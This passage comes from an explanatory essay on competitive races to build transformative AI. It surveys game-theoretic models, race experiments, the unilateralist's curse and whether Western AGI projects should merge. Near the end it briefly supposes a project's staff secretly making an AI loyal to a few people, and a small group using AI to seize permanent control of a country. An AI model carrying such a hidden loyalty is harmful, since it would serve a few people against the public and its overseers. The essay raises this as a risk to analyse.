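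The table gives the conditional risk from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues in two settings.

| Setting | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest skill differences, full enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| | 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Large skill differences, half enmity (μ = 5, e = 0.5) | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
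| | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| | 10 | 0% | 17% | 38% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the lower half of the table shows an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With ten teams, competition is so strong that even the most capable team skimps on safety, and the risk rises to 17%.

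Information about capabilities also usually increases the risk, and in this model the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, small skill differences and moderate enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5), the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public.

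More competitors can raise both the chance that a technology is reached and the chance of disaster. If independent efforts each have a 20% chance of success by some date, going from two efforts to five raises the chance that the technology is reached from 36% to 67%. If the risk of disaster once it is reached also rises from 33% to 67%, as in the upper half of the table, the overall chance of disaster goes from 12% to 45%. The chance that the technology arrives safely falls slightly, from 24% to 22%.

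Lower enmity makes every version of the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by all firms to donate part of any enormous profits, which reduces what they gain by winning. If five firms with μ = 2, e = 1 and public capabilities all pledge half the prize to causes they value half as much as keeping the money, the conditional risk falls from 67% to 54%.

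### When another rival adds no danger

Polborn reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors by assuming that each one ends up using its own version of the technology, so the least restrained version determines the risk for everyone. A competitor that is more careful than the most reckless one loses ground without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, therefore, all competitors are equally reckless, even if some care much less about winning.

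Loosening the restrictions a little has a good chance of changing who wins when there are few players, but rarely changes the winner when there are many. Polborn therefore finds that recklessness is worst with two rivals and falls as more players join. By the model's formula, this holds if the most reckless player values victory less than it fears the catastrophe. If that player values victory more, a third player increases the pressure to take risks.

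The comparison also assumes that no new competitor is more reckless than the most reckless existing one. In practice, a larger field is more likely to include an exceptionally reckless competitor, who could matter more than the number of competitors.

The similarity of rivals' approaches may matter too. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that can launch an AI product now or test it privately first. The firm that launches first keeps a larger share of the market, but this helps later only if both products are safe. If each product has an 80% chance of being safe, both are safe 64% of the time when their risks are independent and 80% when they share the same flaws. Firms with similar technology therefore have more reason to rush. But if private tests are poor, each may wait for the other to launch and reveal whether the shared technology is dangerous.

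### Racing at a loss

In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams doesn't change any team's resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed. The industry as a whole moves faster, and the conditional risk rises.

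They also found a critical number of firms. Below it, each firm can expect to gain from somebody's reaching artificial general intelligence. Above it, each can expect to lose, and they race anyway. Suppose five equal firms compete for a prize of $100 billion, and a disaster, which has a 40% chance, would cost each of them $100 billion. A firm that stays in the race can expect

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28,

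in billions of dollars. If it quits and the others carry on with the same risk, it can expect −40. It stays, although every firm would be better off if nobody built the technology. A single firm facing the same 40% risk would expect a gain of $20 billion.

In this example, quitting would be worthwhile if it brought the risk from the remaining four below 28%. In the three economists' model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed can have the same effect, so adding a competitor can sometimes make the race safer.

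Giving every firm more resources always makes the expected date earlier. With few firms, it also lowers the conditional risk because they put some of the extra resources into safety, but above the critical number of firms, it raises that risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms rush to deploy at an expected loss, and argues that well-designed legal liability could deter them.

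### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan (2026) quantifies such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. If a laboratory goes more slowly, safety researchers have learned more by the time each new level of capability arrives.

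If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept a month's delay as long as it removed at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, enough to make up for getting their profits later. When three labs decide separately, each counts only a third of the hazard it causes, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points. A lab that delays alone also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, which adds another 7.5 points. A racing lab therefore requires a reduction of 8.25 points, about 33 times what it would require under a common rule.

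| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One of three labs slows alone | 0.06%, rivals 35% | 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule for three labs, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
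| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The informative results are the ones that follow from these inputs, such as the 69 months. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The gap between racing and coordination is then much smaller, but coordination is still far safer.

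If only one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, risk falls by just 27% as much as it would if all three did. The other two slow somewhat in response, but under other assumptions they could speed up. According to Gan, when one of N labs slows slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would have without it. That threshold is 3 times for three labs and 15 times for five, so rivals are less likely to follow a lone lab when there are more of them.

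The increase in research from two labs to four depends on how Gan models hazard. In the table, the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same when a lab joins and is divided among more labs, so each counts a smaller part of the harm it does. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, the safety gain that a racing lab demands for a month's delay peaks at 8.3 points with three labs, then falls to 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, because each lab has a smaller chance of the prize to protect. Each lab's research share can therefore fall as labs join, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

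Safety requirements help less if they don't also limit the speed of development. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab used for safety from 5% to 25%, the racing labs also put more into capability research, and the risk fell only from 75% to 54%. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, and in the model it would not slow the race.

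### When two rivals slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace for the whole period, so no lab can punish or reward another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the level that safety knowledge can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

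Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by α − β a year. If both keep pace with safety, each firm's profits grow by g(α − β) a year. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's annual profit growth. If the hazard is lower than this, both firms prefer to race, and do.

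If the hazard is higher, both competitors would rather move at the safe pace, but each may still race if it expects the other to. A leader that slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α of growth. Once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even against a rival that never slows, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

For example, suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, safety advances at half that speed, and the hazard is constant above the safe level. If the hazard is below 5% a year, the firms race. Between 5% and 10%, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 10%, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium, but permanent racing isn't.

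A leader can slow down and let the other firm catch up without losing the race, because the other firm also wants to avoid a disaster and will stop at the safe level. This works only if the leader starts out not too far above that level. If safety is far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps going.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms hide new models for some time before release, one firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of hazard, firms then hold back only if the delay is short enough. Openness is useful when rivals can respond to what they see. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions once and cannot react, and information makes matters worse. In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication of research findings would slow labs to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead.

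Fudenberg and Koh's analysis gives reason for optimism about technologies that are obviously very dangerous, provided there are only two competitors and both judge the danger correctly. Firms that underestimate the danger would race as if it were low.

### How people behave in races

Experiments can test whether people respond to competition as the models assume. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants raced over at least five rounds. Each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half steps and earn more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

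The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's most recent choice. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one.

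Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, being further behind made an unsafe choice more likely, but the result was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. If a player had just chosen unsafe development, being behind didn't have this effect. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. Every race had two players, and the setback affected only the person who had taken the risk, so the results don't show how a third competitor or a shared disaster would change behaviour.

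Evidence from working scientists is stronger, although it concerns the quality of research rather than its danger. The structural biologists in *Race to the Bottom* decide how long to improve a protein structure before publishing it. Suppose a team that comes second loses 21% of its citations. If the team has a 5% chance each month of being beaten, waiting another month lowers its expected citations by about 1%. If the chance is 20%, waiting lowers them by about 4%, so the team will publish unless the extra month's work would raise them by more than that.

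Hill and Stein found that scientists finished the protein structures with the highest predicted citations over two months faster than those with the lowest, and that these structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on measures of accuracy. To check whether this was because important proteins are harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to deposit many different structures and who care less about publishing first. The drop in quality was much smaller for these groups' important structures, which suggests that competition caused a good part of the difference. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who were told that a hypothetical project was more competitive planned to work faster and do fewer checks.

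Later teams usually corrected the poor-quality protein structures by solving them again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work, at about $120,000 per structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. A field may not get a second attempt if its mistake causes a catastrophe.

### One mistaken judgement can be enough

Competition isn't the only reason why more groups can mean more danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the *unilateralist's curse*, which can affect people who have the same good intentions and gain nothing from being first. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, any one of n groups could carry it out alone, and each wrongly judges it worthwhile with probability q. If they judge independently, somebody proceeds with probability

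1 − (1 − q)^n.

This is the same formula as for the chance that at least one effort succeeds. If q is 5%, the chance that somebody proceeds is 5% with one group, 23% with five, 64% with twenty and 92% with fifty. The group that acts tends to be the one that has overestimated the benefits most.

Independence between groups helps when the goal is to reach a technology, but it also raises the chance that at least one group proceeds by mistake. If ten groups each err 5% of the time independently, the chance that at least one proceeds is 40%. Suppose instead that all ten see misleading evidence half the time, which gives each an independent 10% chance of error, and that otherwise nobody errs. Each group still errs 5% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one proceeds falls to 33% because the mistakes cluster.

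Groups can avoid the curse by agreeing to act only if most of them approve. With five groups and q = 5%, requiring a majority cuts the chance that a harmful project goes ahead from 23% to about 0.1%. However, the rule also blocks some beneficial projects. If each group correctly recognises a beneficial project 60% of the time, at least one of the five will go ahead 99% of the time, but a majority will approve it only 68% of the time. The rule therefore makes most sense for projects whose harm would be large and hard to reverse.

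### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes philosophy students who learn about the dangers of superintelligent AI and ask why people are still building it. The usual answer is that there is an arms race, so if one group held back, another would get the technology instead.

One group's withdrawal delays the technology less when more groups are trying. In the earlier example, where each effort has a 5% chance of success a year, losing one of ten efforts adds less than three months to the expected wait, while losing one of two adds ten years. Rediscovery rates suggest that the next group might take decades to reach an ordinary scientific result. The claim is therefore most plausible for famous goals with many well-funded competitors.

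Competitors can also be mistaken about what their rivals are doing. Germany never came close to building the bomb that many Manhattan Project scientists feared. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, but the project finished the bomb without him.

A team that withdraws from a race can make the technology safer, even if somebody else is certain to build it. In the upper half of the table from *Racing to the Precipice*, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 67% to 60% when each team knows only its own capability. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. A common rule could reduce the risk much more than either of these.

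Acting on the belief that a rival will build the technology anyway can make that belief true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Between the two thresholds that Fudenberg and Koh found, each firm races only because it expects the other to. Each could then correctly say that the other will build the technology anyway, although both would slow down if they expected each other to.

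A better reason for joining is that a careful lab might displace a careless one. Suppose nine labs each have a conditional risk of 30%, and a tenth joins with a risk of 10%. If all ten are equally likely to be first, the average risk falls from 30% to 28%. But if the newcomer makes the other nine hurry, and their risk rises above about 32%, the average is higher than before. The technology also arrives sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. A lab that uses this argument therefore has to show that it is considerably safer than its rivals and that it doesn't make them much less safe.

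### One project or several

If extra teams increase the danger, governments could merge them. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge, and some proposals would combine all Western work on artificial general intelligence in a single project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues, with great uncertainty, that a single project is probably a bad idea.

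A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps by less than expected. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivals also have reasons to be safer, because they can expose one another's failures and customers may prefer a product they trust.

Merging US projects could either ease or intensify competition with China. Pooling computing power might give the United States a larger lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But a merger might prompt China to combine its own projects and speed up, and a US government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

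Forethought mainly objects that a single project would have too much power. Fewer independent experts could notice if, for example, its staff had secretly made the AI loyal to a few people. Separate companies also have to sell access to their best systems to keep up with one another, while a single project could keep its best systems for itself. A government could require the project to share access and accept oversight, but could later change those rules. At worst, a small group might use the AI to take permanent control of a country.

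The effect on security is less clear. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target for thieves.

Forethought gives no probabilities, so its conclusion depends on how one weighs a disaster caused by haste against a dictatorship made possible by concentrated power. Its case against a merger is strongest if governments can restrain several companies effectively. Like any single effort, a merged project could also fail completely if it settled on one approach that proved unworkable or unsafe.

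Governments could instead keep several projects and limit how fast they all go, as in Gan's common rule. The labs could still check one another's work and try different approaches. But competition law may restrict agreements between rival companies, and any lab that secretly broke the limit would gain a lead over those that obeyed it.
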